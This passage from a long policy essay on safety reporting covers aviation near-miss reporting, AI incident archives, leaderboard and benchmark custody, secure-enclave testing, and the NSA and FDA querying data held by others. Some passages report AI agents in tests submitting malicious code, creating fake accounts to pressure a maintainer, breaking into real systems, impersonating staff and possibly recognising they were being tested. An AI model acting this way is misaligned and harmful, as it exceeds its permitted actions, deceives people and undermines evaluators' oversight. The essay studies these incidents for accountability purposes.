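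The FAA can still act on information from elsewhere. If a controller saw the pilot on the runway and reported her, the FAA could investigate and find that she broke a rule. It would not fine her or suspend her licence, however, if she met four conditions:

- She broke the rule by accident.
- The event did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that she was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA had not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
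- She can prove that she reported the event to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it.

Until 1979, the waiver of penalties was broader, and one person's report protected everyone involved in the incident. Langhorne Bond, who then led the FAA, tried to abolish the waiver. He told Congress that the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, but that the waiver had prevented another 116. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file a report whenever they might have come close to breaking a rule.

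John Burton, the congressman whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, examined the claim and found that about 28% of the failed cases failed because the FAA did not, or could not, ask NASA within 45 days whether a report existed. He found faults in the FAA's equipment or procedures in 40% of the failed cases. If those groups don't overlap, the waiver itself may have blocked only about 37 cases in two years.

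Under a compromise between Bond and the aviation organisations, the waiver would protect only the person who filed the report, the FAA could finish its investigation, and the ban on using reports as evidence became a regulation. This seems better than either the old rule or Bond's proposal, because pilots still had a reason to report but were no longer protected by a colleague's report. Reporting also continued after the change. ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, though part of that growth came from airlines forwarding their internal reports. A trial of safe harbours for AI developers could start with this narrower waiver.

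### What voluntary reports cannot show

ASRS does not investigate the reports it receives, apart from some follow-up on its alerts. The FAA warns that even senior pilots often misjudge how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence, as flight recorders show. Some people may also play down their own part in a mistake they report. NASA's analysts can ask questions, but they can't inspect an aircraft or demand its recordings.

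The reports also can't show how often something happens. Suppose there are 1,000 near collisions one year and pilots report 10% of them, or 100. The next year there are only 800, but a publicity campaign persuades pilots to report 20%, or 160. Reports have risen by 60% even though near collisions have fallen by 20%. ASRS reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. That drop is little help in judging whether the average flight was safer.

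The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) confirms that voluntary reports can't provide statistically valid measures of safety. It also notes that researchers had not shown that changes in the rate of minor incidents predict changes in the rate of fatal accidents. A regulator that rewarded AI developers for reporting fewer near misses might therefore be rewarding underreporting, or tracking events that have little to do with the disasters it wants to prevent.

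Voluntary reports are still useful. One pilot's description of a confusing marking is enough reason for an airport to inspect it, even if no other pilot was confused. Reports can also explain things that automatic records leave out. Flight recorders cover every flight on a suitably equipped aircraft, but they do not record what the pilot intended. Similarly, the transcripts of OpenAI's agents showed which messages the agents exchanged, but not why the staff on call in June thought the test could continue.

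### The pilot survey that NASA withheld

NASA tried to fill the gap in the statistics with a survey, the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service. Its contractor, Battelle, drew a sample from a register of licensed pilots and telephoned them instead of waiting for them to come forward. Interviewers asked how many hours they had recently flown and how often they had experienced bird strikes, engine failures, near collisions and other events. Dividing events by hours flown would give a rate, and repeating the survey would show whether that rate was changing.

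Between April 2001 and December 2004, Battelle interviewed about 25,000 airline pilots and 5,000 pilots of private and other aircraft. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Final Memorandum on the Review of the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2008) puts the cost at $11.23 million, or roughly $370 per interview. NASA published no analysis of the results.

The Associated Press learned of the findings from someone familiar with the survey and spent 14 months trying to obtain the data under the Freedom of Information Act. In the AP's October 2007 story, which CBS News ran as *NASA Mum, But Airline Mishaps More Common*, the source says pilots reported at least twice as many bird strikes, near midair collisions and runway incursions as other government systems had recorded. FAA officials had questioned the high numbers at a briefing in 2003.

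NASA refused the request. Thomas Luedtke, a senior official, wrote that releasing the data "could materially affect the public confidence in, and the commercial welfare of" airlines and other aviation companies. He also cited pilot confidentiality, though the survey identified neither the pilots nor their airlines. Days before the story appeared, NASA told Battelle to return all the project's data and then purge its computers. This would have left the data only with NASA, and no one outside the agency could have contradicted its account of them.

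The story prompted a congressional inquiry. AviationPros' *Airline profits not valued more than safety, NASA says* (2007) reports that Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, disowned Luedtke's reasoning. At a hearing on 31 October, he promised to release the data, and NASA posted a redacted version on 31 December. The data became public because an insider talked, journalists persisted and members of Congress could summon the head of the agency.

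The inspector general gives a more innocent explanation for NASA's long delay in publishing. Groups of experts had failed to agree on whether the data were valid or what NASA should release, which made it reluctant to publish anything. There was some basis for these doubts, as the National Research Council found many implausibly large answers, confusing questions and a sample with too many pilots of large aircraft. It advised against using the public data to calculate rates. The GAO, Congress's audit office, assessed the survey's design more favorably in *Aviation Safety* (2009) but also found problems with the sample.

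However, the council's committee had to work from the redacted data. NASA had grouped the interviews by year, which made it impossible to study seasonal changes, and had replaced exact flying hours with broad categories. Poor data quality is a good reason to publish a survey with warnings, or to let independent statisticians examine it in private, but not for its only custodian to withhold it from everyone. Protecting airlines' profits is an even worse reason to withhold it.

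A few years earlier, NASA had argued that as the independent administrator of ASRS it was "not tempted to filter the data". NASA had less reason than the FAA to distrust or punish pilots, but it was not indifferent to the industry it worked with. ASRS also had safeguards that the survey lacked: a regular newsletter, a searchable collection of reports, and an advisory committee of aviation groups that had already shown in 1979 that it would fight the government in public. An AI custodian should have to decide what it will publish, and when, before it collects anything.

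### Public archives and a members' club

The AI Incident Database, a public archive, cites aviation's databases as a model, but its material is very different. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and the archive groups reports about the same event under one number. Sidhu and colleagues quote its definition of an incident, which covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. An entry is therefore an indexed allegation, not the result of an investigation. Atherton (2026) writes in *AI Incident Roundup* that the archive added 148 incidents between May and July 2026 and had reached Incident 1618. The archive also offers several ways to classify incidents, but nobody has applied any of them to the whole collection.

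The Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit, runs the AI Incident Database and needs money to maintain it. In a funding appeal, the nonprofit says that the database had more than 400,000 active users in 2025 and announces a one-year trial of sponsorship by AI safety and compliance companies, led by Trustible. Sponsors get direct input into the database's development and early, guaranteed access to its data. They are less likely than developers to want incidents hidden, but companies that sell compliance services may benefit if AI looks dangerous. Publishing sponsors' requests would help readers judge whether sponsorship affects what the database includes.

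The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, collects far more entries by using software to search the news. In mid-September 2026 the OECD monitor listed about 17,629 "incidents and hazards", roughly 11 times as many as the AI Incident Database. One of the newest was a warning by China's minister of state security about threats from AI. The total is therefore not a count of accidents, since it includes warnings that may only point to a hazard.

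Some of the OECD monitor's entries include an explanation, marked "AI generated", of why the event qualifies. One such entry covers fraudsters who imitated an actress's face and voice to advertise false cures. The monitor also reports incidents as a share of all AI news. That share has fallen, which could be because AI became safer or because newspapers ran more stories about other AI topics, such as AI companies' stock prices. As with ASRS, calculating a failure rate would require knowing how much people used AI and what proportion of failures became news.

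AI developers have a private channel for sharing safety information. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced in March 2025 that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities in frontier AI. Its members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A company may speak more freely to competitors with the same problem than to a regulator. Members can also discuss technical details that would be unsafe to publish, though outsiders can't see how often they share information.

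| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | Frontier Model Forum agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Donations, project funding and sponsors | Governments | Member companies |
| Sources | Public submissions, mostly news | News found by software | Member companies |
| Verification | Editors index allegations | Largely automated classification | No public verification |
| Access | Public | Public | Members |
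| Governance | A nonprofit's board | An intergovernmental body | Member companies |
| Latest size or status | Incident 1618, July 2026 | About 17,629 entries, September 2026 | Signed by all members, announced March 2025 |

An archive built from news could not have recorded the attack on Hugging Face until the company disclosed it on 16 July. Under the Forum's agreement, OpenAI could have told other developers about the agents' messages in June, and they could have checked whether their own agents were doing the same. But Hugging Face had not signed the agreement, so it might not have received the warning.

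United's internal warning in 1974 had the same limitation. NASA calls reporting systems within a single company "closed", and notes that fear of lawsuits can distort what people report. Companies may also suppress information that would embarrass them or help a competitor. The Forum improves on this by including several companies, but they all benefit when the public thinks frontier AI is under control. Most airlines with closed systems now also pass reports to ASRS. The Forum's members could likewise send reports to a neutral custodian, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

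The US government has proposed something between a public archive and a members-only group. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share intelligence about AI security threats among operators of critical infrastructure. It could, for example, warn a power company about a new way to hijack its AI assistant. Collecting reports from engineers whose own AI agents misbehaved is not part of the centre's proposed role.

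### What an AI counterpart to NASA would need

An AI custodian would need to lack the power to punish the people who report to it. NIST meets this condition and has already run workshops on incidents. But it belongs to the Department of Commerce, which also promotes American business, and the withheld survey shows how concern for an industry can affect an agency that doesn't regulate it. If NIST took the job, a law should require it to publish anonymised reports and forbid it from withholding them to protect companies' reputations or profits.

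Protection from government penalties would not be enough, though. A pilot mainly fears losing her licence, which the FAA can promise not to take away. An AI engineer has no such licence, but her employer could take away her job and shares, and possibly sue her for breaking a confidentiality agreement. A law would therefore have to stop developers from punishing employees who report near misses in good faith. SB 53's whistleblower protections concern catastrophic dangers, so an engineer worried about a few agents sharing a message board might not qualify.

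The custodian should also have its own funding, which ASRS does not. The FAA was paying for ASRS when Bond tried to end the waiver in 1979, and he argued that its collapse wouldn't matter because the FAA already knew about most of the problems it revealed. ASRS had unions, aircraft owners and a congressional subcommittee to defend it, but AI engineers have no organisation comparable to the pilots' union. A budget fixed for several years, perhaps funded by a mandatory charge on large developers, would make the custodian harder to threaten. It would also avoid the dependence on sponsors that the AI Incident Database has had to consider.

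Technical experts may be harder to hire. ASRS can hire retired pilots and controllers who know the work and no longer depend on an airline. Frontier AI is too young to have many retired experts, and people who leave a developer may still own shares in it. The custodian could require its analysts to sell such shares and wait before returning to the industry, but it would have to pay them well. The analysts would need to tell whether an engineer's brief note about unusual traffic described a harmless fault or agents escaping a test. Being able to telephone the engineer would be especially useful, because her first report might omit the detail that distinguished the two.

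Reporters would have to believe that the custodian could keep them anonymous. Thousands of airline pilots send reports every month, and many of them make similar mistakes at the same airports. At a frontier developer, perhaps only five people would know about a particular alert, so removing an engineer's name would hide her identity from the public but not from her manager. The custodian could send urgent warnings to every developer without describing the event, and delay the full account until it had similar reports from other companies. It could also accept reports from the many organisations that use AI agents, which would make each reporter harder to identify. Some accounts would still be too distinctive to publish, and the custodian would have to keep them out of the database.

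Users should have seats on the body that oversees the custodian, as aviation groups have on ASRS's advisory committee. That would follow Ostrom's principle that monitors answer to the people who depend on them. But a committee made up only of developers and their staff might back a decision like NASA's to spare the airlines embarrassment. The committee would also need members who represent people harmed by AI, with the right to see what the custodian has decided not to publish.

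Voluntary reports should not replace compulsory ones. The FAA still requires reports under its other rules, and it can still investigate a pilot who has filed a report with NASA. Similarly, a developer would have to report a serious incident to Cal OES or the AI Office even if one of its engineers had already reported it to the neutral custodian. Neither kind of report would show how common near misses are. To measure that, someone would have to examine a random sample of test transcripts from each developer, under publication rules agreed in advance.

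An AI custodian might receive very few reports in its first year. The FAA's mailbox was empty in 1975 even though pilots were making mistakes and discussing them with each other, so a lack of reports would be a reason to ask engineers what was stopping them from reporting.

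## AI test results held by leaderboards, evaluators and governments

Unlike pilots, who may need protection before they will report a mistake, AI developers seldom need encouragement to publish good test scores. Bad scores are the ones that go missing, since whoever holds the results can choose which to publish. Anyone who has the test questions can also train a model on them, which makes the model's score a poor guide to its ability.

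Keeping the questions secret prevents such training, but it also stops outsiders from finding faults like those Kirgis and colleagues found in the airline test. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) calls organisations that hide some or all of their testing process "private evaluators". These include companies that curate their own tests, such as Scale AI, as well as Chatbot Arena, where members of the public write the questions and judge the answers.

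### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as an academic project and became the best-known ranking of AI models. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The leaderboard turns these votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to estimate skill from who beats whom. A model with score *A* beats a model with score *B* with probability 1/(1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400)), so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

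The method assumes that the votes are a fair sample of each model's performance. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the Arena's practices made the sample unfair. They gathered records of about two million votes on 243 models from 42 providers, covering January 2024 to April 2025, along with the history of the published scores. Between January and March 2025 they also collected about 5,800 contests from the site to spot models that were competing under code names.

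"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 study of Chatbot Arena, found that some developers could test several unannounced versions of a model at once and publish only their preferred version's score. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released its Llama 4 models, and another 16 on the Arena's image leaderboard. Google tested ten, and the start-up Reka tested one. The researchers saw no private tests by academic labs, and suspect that only certain developers knew private testing was possible.

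Testing many versions raises the published score even if none of them is better than the rest. Suppose every version of a model deserves a score of 1,200, but luck in the voting shifts each result, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, the best score will on average be:

| Versions tested | Average best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 1,206 |
| 5 | 1,212 |
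| 10 | 1,215 |
| 27 | 1,220 |

A rival whose better model has a true score of 1,210 would on average finish ten points behind a company that tested 27 versions. The advantage is pure luck, so it would disappear if the leaderboard discarded the old votes and tested the winning version again.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard. They submitted two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a model from Cohere, where most of them work. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so a gap of this size was ordinary chance, but a developer that published only the higher score would have gained four places. The researchers then submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. Chance alone is a less likely explanation for that gap, so choosing the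 higher-scoring version might have been partly luck and partly a sensible decision to release the better model.

The same ambiguity affects the simulation by Singh and colleagues. They report its result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Voting errors of ten points are too small to produce either gain. Most of the simulated gain presumably comes from real differences in quality between the versions, and picking the best of them is ordinary product development. The practice is still unfair if only a few companies can use the Arena's visitors to help them choose.

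Nobody outside the Arena and the companies can say how much Meta or Google gained, because the scores of the private versions were never public.

### Who received the visitors' questions

The Arena's visitors also supply data for free. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together accounted for 29.7%. The operators decide how often each model appears. A model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's contests, while the maximum for a Reka model was 3.3%. Private testing widens the gap further. When Cohere went from testing one version to testing three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

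A developer that runs its own model sees every prompt the Arena sends to it. A developer whose model runs on another company's computers may have to ask the Arena for data, and can get data from only 20% of the contests involving its models. To test how useful such data are, Singh and colleagues trained a model on mixtures containing different shares of Arena data. As the share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test that resembles the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its performance on other tasks improved little, so a company could climb the leaderboard by learning what Arena visitors like, without improving its model much in general.

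The operators also control which models stay in the contest. They had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, but officially listed only 47 as retired. This can distort the remaining models' scores, because the Bradley–Terry method needs a well-connected network of contests to compare models that were never matched directly.

Cohere competes with the companies it criticises, and its staff disclose that they began the study after noticing that one of their own models seemed to appear too rarely. Most of the votes they analysed come from public releases, so others can repeat much of the work, though they cannot do this with the private scores.

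The leaderboard's operators rejected much of the study. They called the simulation flawed, said they publish scores only for the versions that companies release, and argued that it isn't unfair for one company to submit more tests than another. Publishing scores only for released versions answers the charge that a company can advertise one model's score and sell another. It doesn't remove the luck in the table above, because a company can release whichever version got the luckiest score. The operators had already promised in April 2025 to tighten their rules, after Meta promoted the score of an experimental Llama 4 model that differed from the one people could download.

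The Arena has since become a company. It raised $100 million from investors in May 2025 and later began selling evaluations to businesses, including the developers it ranks. That income makes its independence from the developers more important and probably harder to keep.

Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time. Publishing every score seems the better remedy, since a reader who knows that a score is the best of 27 can discount it. Developers might object that an embarrassing early version would attract bad press. The Arena could meet that objection by publishing the private scores on the day the finished model is released, or at least by stating how many versions the developer had tried.

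### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

The dispute over FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, was about who had the answers, while the one over Chatbot Arena was mainly about who could withhold scores. Epoch AI, a research group that measures progress in AI, announced FrontierMath in November 2024. The next month, OpenAI announced a record score on the test for its o3 model.

OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them and could see both the problems and the solutions, apart from a set that Epoch was still preparing. Epoch needed permission from OpenAI to reveal the company's involvement. It asked before the November announcement but received permission only shortly before OpenAI announced o3. Epoch then named OpenAI as a funder without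 disclosing that OpenAI owned the problems and had access to them. It disclosed this in January 2025, after a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to the arrangement.

Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about OpenAI's role. The contract did not prevent Epoch AI from telling them that an AI company was paying, and Epoch AI concedes that it should have been more open. Knowing this, a mathematician might reasonably have refused to help a developer test its own product, or asked for a higher fee.

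Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. A commenter on the LessWrong post replied, "Get that agreement in writing." OpenAI denied using the problems to guide o3's development, and there is no public evidence that it did. A company that trains on a test loses a reliable measure of its own progress, but that matters less when it wants publicity than when it wants to know what to fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, who believed that OpenAI had reported the score accurately but said that Epoch "can't vouch for it" before running its own test.

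Epoch's remedy was a held-out set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not see, though it would see the problems themselves. If a model did much better on the other problems than on these, Epoch would have reason to suspect that it had learned the answers. The check is useful but coarse, because a model that can solve a quarter of such problems without memorised answers will usually score between 13% and 37% on a set of 50. The set could therefore expose wholesale memorisation but might miss an advantage of a few points. OpenAI could also pay mathematicians to solve the 50 problems, though this would be expensive and difficult to present as accidental.

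Under the contract, Epoch may test any model and publish the result without OpenAI's consent, so OpenAI cannot suppress a rival's high score. However, Epoch needs OpenAI's written permission to show the commissioned questions and answers to anyone else, which means a rival that suspects a question is faulty can't get it from Epoch unless OpenAI agrees.

Disclosure about Epoch's FrontierMath test has improved. Our World in Data, which republishes the scores, tells readers that OpenAI funded the test, that OpenAI's models are among those ranked, and that only 12 problems are public. In October 2026 Epoch also began Benchmark Reviews, which label other organisations' tests as verified, flawed or lacking enough information to judge (Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Such reviews could catch errors in a test's questions or grading. Epoch sells benchmarks as well as reviewing them, so another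 organisation should review FrontierMath.

### Testing a model without exchanging secrets

An evaluator wouldn't need a held-out set if it could test a model without showing the developer any questions. But normally the evaluator doesn't want to send its questions to the developer's computers, and the developer doesn't want to send the model's weights to the evaluator.

MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a trial that protected both. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unused prompts from an established safety test. The model and the prompts met inside a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer that is designed to keep even the computer's owner from reading what is inside. It worked roughly as follows:

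1. AVERI and Google agreed on the code that would run the test.
2. The hardware produced a proof, called an attestation, that the enclave was running that code and nothing else.
3. AVERI's prompts and Google's weights entered the enclave in encrypted form.
4. The model answered the prompts, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate evaluation with its own private prompts on harmful content in Singapore.

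If the hardware works as intended, Google cannot train on the questions or alter the answers, and AVERI cannot steal the model. This is a stronger safeguard than a verbal promise. The arrangement still requires some trust, because the enclave was Google's and someone must check that the model inside it is the one customers use. The enclave also can't prevent selective publication, which depends on whether the contract lets the evaluator publish a result the developer dislikes.

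### Evaluators and the right to publish

Evaluators differ in who pays them and in how much they need a developer's cooperation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is publicly funded. METR (2026) says its standard policy is to take no payment from a developer for an independent assessment but to accept free use of the developer's models. Neither organisation therefore risks losing a developer's fee, whereas the auditors that companies hire under the White House accord will. But both organisations need developers to let them test unreleased models, and a developer can attach conditions to that access. OpenAI, for example, reserved the right to redact METR and Redwood's report.

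The American counterpart of AISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of NIST and is also publicly funded. It has tested models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose model weights anyone can download. DeepSeek did not have to agree to the test and had no opportunity to edit the report. The centre needs the developer's help to test an unreleased American model, so the terms of their agreement may affect what the public learns more than the centre's source of funding does.

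A publicly funded evaluator is not a neutral custodian of records about its own mistakes. In July 2026 AISI discovered that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* says it runs such tests under "deliberately permissive conditions", with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. AISI says the agents caused no real-world harm.

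AISI had designed the test and held its records, so it was in much the same position as OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face. It published a technical report, planned an outside review by METR, and then investigated why the model had exceeded its limits. The second investigation, published on 23 October (AISI, 2026), is a good example of what a separate evaluator adds. Anthropic analysed the incident independently, and both organisations described Mythos 5 as the most aggressive model they had tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because training had improved them or because they had detected that they were being tested.

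If training explains the improvement, customers can expect similar behaviour from the newer models in ordinary use, but if the models recognised the test, their good results may overstate how safe they are outside it. If Anthropic alone had held the transcripts, the public might have heard only one explanation.

### Transcripts that Anthropic's first search missed

A developer may not know what its own records contain. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. It had found them with an automated search of about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude might have had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff noticed the gap in August while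 collecting transcripts to share with METR.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of tests and training. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others of similar severity.

The larger search is reassuring, but Anthropic used its own model to judge the behaviour of its own models, a weakness the inquiry at OpenAI shared. The second stage also could not recover any relevant transcripts that the first scan missed. Another organisation could test for such misses by planting known examples among the 481 million and counting how many the search found.

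Anthropic found the missing transcripts because it had to assemble a collection for METR, which had not yet read them. A regular duty to hand over test records might uncover gaps in the same way, even if the recipient had time to read only a fraction of the records.

### The agents that visited Epoch's website

Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports three events in October 2026 involving Trajectory Labs, a public benefit corporation. During another organization's alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, agents probed Epoch's website and impersonated its staff. Epoch says the agents accessed no private data.

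Epoch is well placed to make that claim about its own site. It knows who works for it, and a website's logs can show which pages a visitor requested and whether the server sent anything private in reply. But such logs can't show why the agents behaved as they did, and Hugging Face's logs couldn't in July either, so an investigator would also need the transcripts of the evaluation.

Each set of records could also reveal gaps in the other. If an evaluator's transcripts showed five attempts on a website and the site's owner had counted three, the owner would know to look for two more. If the transcripts showed only two, the evaluator would know that its collection had a gap like the one in Anthropic's. The two organisations could compare records by exchanging the time of each attempt, without sharing private transcripts or a list of the site's weaknesses. Both might still miss the same inconspicuous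 attempt, but neither could hide an attempt the other had recorded unless the other agreed not to disclose it.

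## Phone records and drug-safety data that stay with those who collect them

An AI evaluator and a website's owner can compare the times of attempted break-ins without sharing the rest of their records. Federated querying applies the same idea on a larger scale. An agency sends one question to several organisations, each runs it on its own data, and the agency combines the answers. The National Security Agency (NSA) began searching phone companies' call records in roughly this way in 2015 but gave up after about three years. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines and monitors their safety, still queries health insurers' data this way.

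### The NSA's central store of phone records

Before 2015 the NSA held the phone records itself. A secret court, relying on Section 215 of the 2001 Patriot Act, ordered phone companies to send the agency their customers' call records every day. A record showed which number had called which, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The NSA kept the records for five years.

An analyst who suspected that a terrorist was using a number could look up every number in contact with it, then those numbers' contacts, and then the contacts of those contacts. If everyone had 100 contacts and no two people shared any, one suspect would lead to 100 numbers at the first step, 10,000 at the second and a million at the third. Real people share many contacts, which lowers the total, but almost everyone an analyst could reach this way had done nothing suspicious. In early 2014, after the former contractor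 Edward Snowden revealed the programme, President Obama limited analysts to two steps and required a judge to approve each starting number except in an emergency.

The government argued that analysts needed a comprehensive set of records to trace connections, but they never had one. Butler (2014), in *New Reports Reveal Flaw in Government’s Justification for NSA Metadata Program*, relays officials' estimate that the NSA was collecting records of less than 30% of domestic calls, because it lacked data from most mobile carriers. If two suspects communicate through a go-between, and the NSA has a 30% chance of holding a record of each of the two calls, it has both records only 9% of the time. Suspects who call often would give it more chances, but Butler is right that the gap badly weakened the case for collecting everything.

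The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, examined the programme's results in January 2014. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation. The NSA had taken on the privacy risks of storing the records centrally without getting the complete set of records that was supposed to justify doing so.

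### How the NSA queried phone companies after 2015

The USA Freedom Act, which Congress passed in June 2015, left phone records with telecommunications companies but let the NSA query them, according to PBS's *NSA deletion of call records raising questions*. The government first had to persuade the secret court that there were reasonable grounds to link a phone number to international terrorism. The NSA then sent the number to the companies, which searched their files and returned the records of its calls and texts. The NSA sent back the numbers in those records, and the companies returned the records of their calls and texts too. One court order could keep new records coming every day for up to 180 days.

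The companies didn't have to keep records longer than they otherwise would. The government paid their reasonable costs, and the law protected them from lawsuits for complying.

The NSA still received large numbers of call records under the new system. According to the intelligence agencies' annual transparency reports, it received about 151 million in 2016 from orders covering 42 targets, 534 million in 2017 from 40 targets, and 434 million in 2018 from 11. The 2017 average was more than 13 million records per target.

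These are counts of records, not people, and they include duplicates. Suppose a target is in contact with 500 numbers, each of which makes or receives 20 calls and texts a day. That produces 3.65 million records a year, or 7.3 million if two companies each report every call and text. A query about one target could therefore return millions of raw records about identifiable people. The NSA stored these results, so a law meant to leave custody with the companies also gave the NSA a new central collection.

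### The 2018 deletion and the end of the programme

NSA (2018) announced that on 23 May the agency had begun deleting every call record it had obtained under the programme since 2015. Analysts had noticed "technical irregularities" in data from the phone companies, which had sent some records that the NSA was not authorised to receive. The agency decided to delete all the records because, it said, separating these from the lawful ones was infeasible.

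The deletion protected the people whose records the NSA should never have had, but it also removed the best evidence of how many there were. The NSA decided to delete the records together with the Justice Department and the office that oversees the intelligence agencies, and it informed Congress and the oversight board. The Justice Department informed the court. Nobody representing the callers took part, and callers could no longer find out from the records whether the NSA had wrongly obtained theirs.

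The digital rights group EFF (2018) saw the announcement as part of a pattern in which the NSA breaks the law and blames technical problems. Outsiders couldn't easily test that accusation because the NSA's statement left out the companies' names, the nature of the fault and the number of unauthorised records. The NSA also said the root cause had been dealt with, but documents that the American Civil Liberties Union obtained in 2019 showed that the agency received another batch of unauthorised records in October 2018, less than four months after that assurance.

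The NSA stopped using the programme in early 2019, and the programme's legal authority expired in March 2020. A month earlier, the oversight board reported that the programme had cost about $100 million over four years and contributed to 15 intelligence reports. Only two gave the FBI information it didn't already have. The FBI looked into a person because of one report but took no further action, and it opened an investigation because of the other. The board found no sign that officials had deliberately sought records they knew were off limits. The programme seems to have failed because it was expensive, error-prone and seldom useful, and moving the records back to the phone companies did little to fix those faults.

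### How the FDA's Sentinel system works

The FDA built Sentinel after Congress told it in 2007 to watch for side effects using medical data from many sources. Health insurers already had records of which drugs their members had collected and why they had gone to hospital, but each company stored this information differently. In the pilot version, Mini-Sentinel, each participating insurer, or "data partner", copied its data into a standard set of tables, with separate tables for periods of insurance, drugs dispensed by pharmacies, diagnoses and other information.

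FDA's *Modular Program Report* describes a 2012 query that identified drugs by standard product codes and diagnoses by standard medical codes. The query also relied on every partner sorting medical visits into the same five settings, such as an inpatient stay or an emergency department. Because of this common format, a programmer could write the query once and expect "dispensed warfarin" or "admitted to hospital" to mean the same thing in every partner's tables.

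A query then goes through four steps:

1. The FDA chooses the drugs, diagnoses, dates and other settings for a standard program.
2. A coordinating centre sends the same package to every partner.
3. Each partner runs the package on its own computers and returns a table of totals.
4. The centre adds up the totals.

Partners have to return how long patients were at risk as well as the number of harmful events. If partner *i* recorded *eᵢ* bleeds over *tᵢ* days of treatment, the pooled rate is Σ*eᵢ*/Σ*tᵢ*. Suppose a small insurer had one bleed in 20,000 days and a large one had 15 in about 1,012,000. Their rates are 5 and 1.5 per 100,000 days, which average to more than 3. The pooled rate is 1.6, because the large insurer contributes nearly all of the treatment days.

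Before using each new batch of data, the coordinating centre also checks it for missing or invalid codes, tables that contradict one another and sudden changes since the previous batch. If an insurer's recorded hospital admissions halved in one month, the centre could ask whether fewer members had been admitted or some records were missing.

### The first answer about dabigatran and bleeding

The query the FDA sent on 1 August 2012 concerned dabigatran, a blood thinner sold as Pradaxa and prescribed for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. All blood thinners can cause bleeding, but Ross Southworth, Reichman and Unger (2013) explain in *Dabigatran and Postmarketing Reports of Bleeding* that after the drug's approval in October 2010, the FDA received an unusually high rate of bleeding reports, higher than for warfarin, the older alternative.

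Voluntary reports about medicines have the same weakness as pilots' reports to NASA, because they depend on how many people decide to report. A doctor may report a bleed in a patient on a new drug but consider one in a patient on warfarin too ordinary to report. The FDA therefore asked its partners how often bleeding happened among patients taking each drug, whether or not anyone had reported it.

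The program looked for people with atrial fibrillation who started dabigatran or warfarin between October 2010 and the end of 2011 and had taken neither drug in the previous 183 days. It counted bleeds in the stomach, intestines or brain that led to a hospital stay or an emergency visit. The 10,599 new users of dabigatran had 16 stomach or intestinal bleeds in about 1.03 million days at risk, while the 43,541 new users of warfarin had 160 in about 4.57 million. There were 8 brain bleeds on dabigatran and 109 on warfarin. Warfarin users had more than twice the rate of stomach and intestinal bleeds and about three times the rate of brain bleeds.

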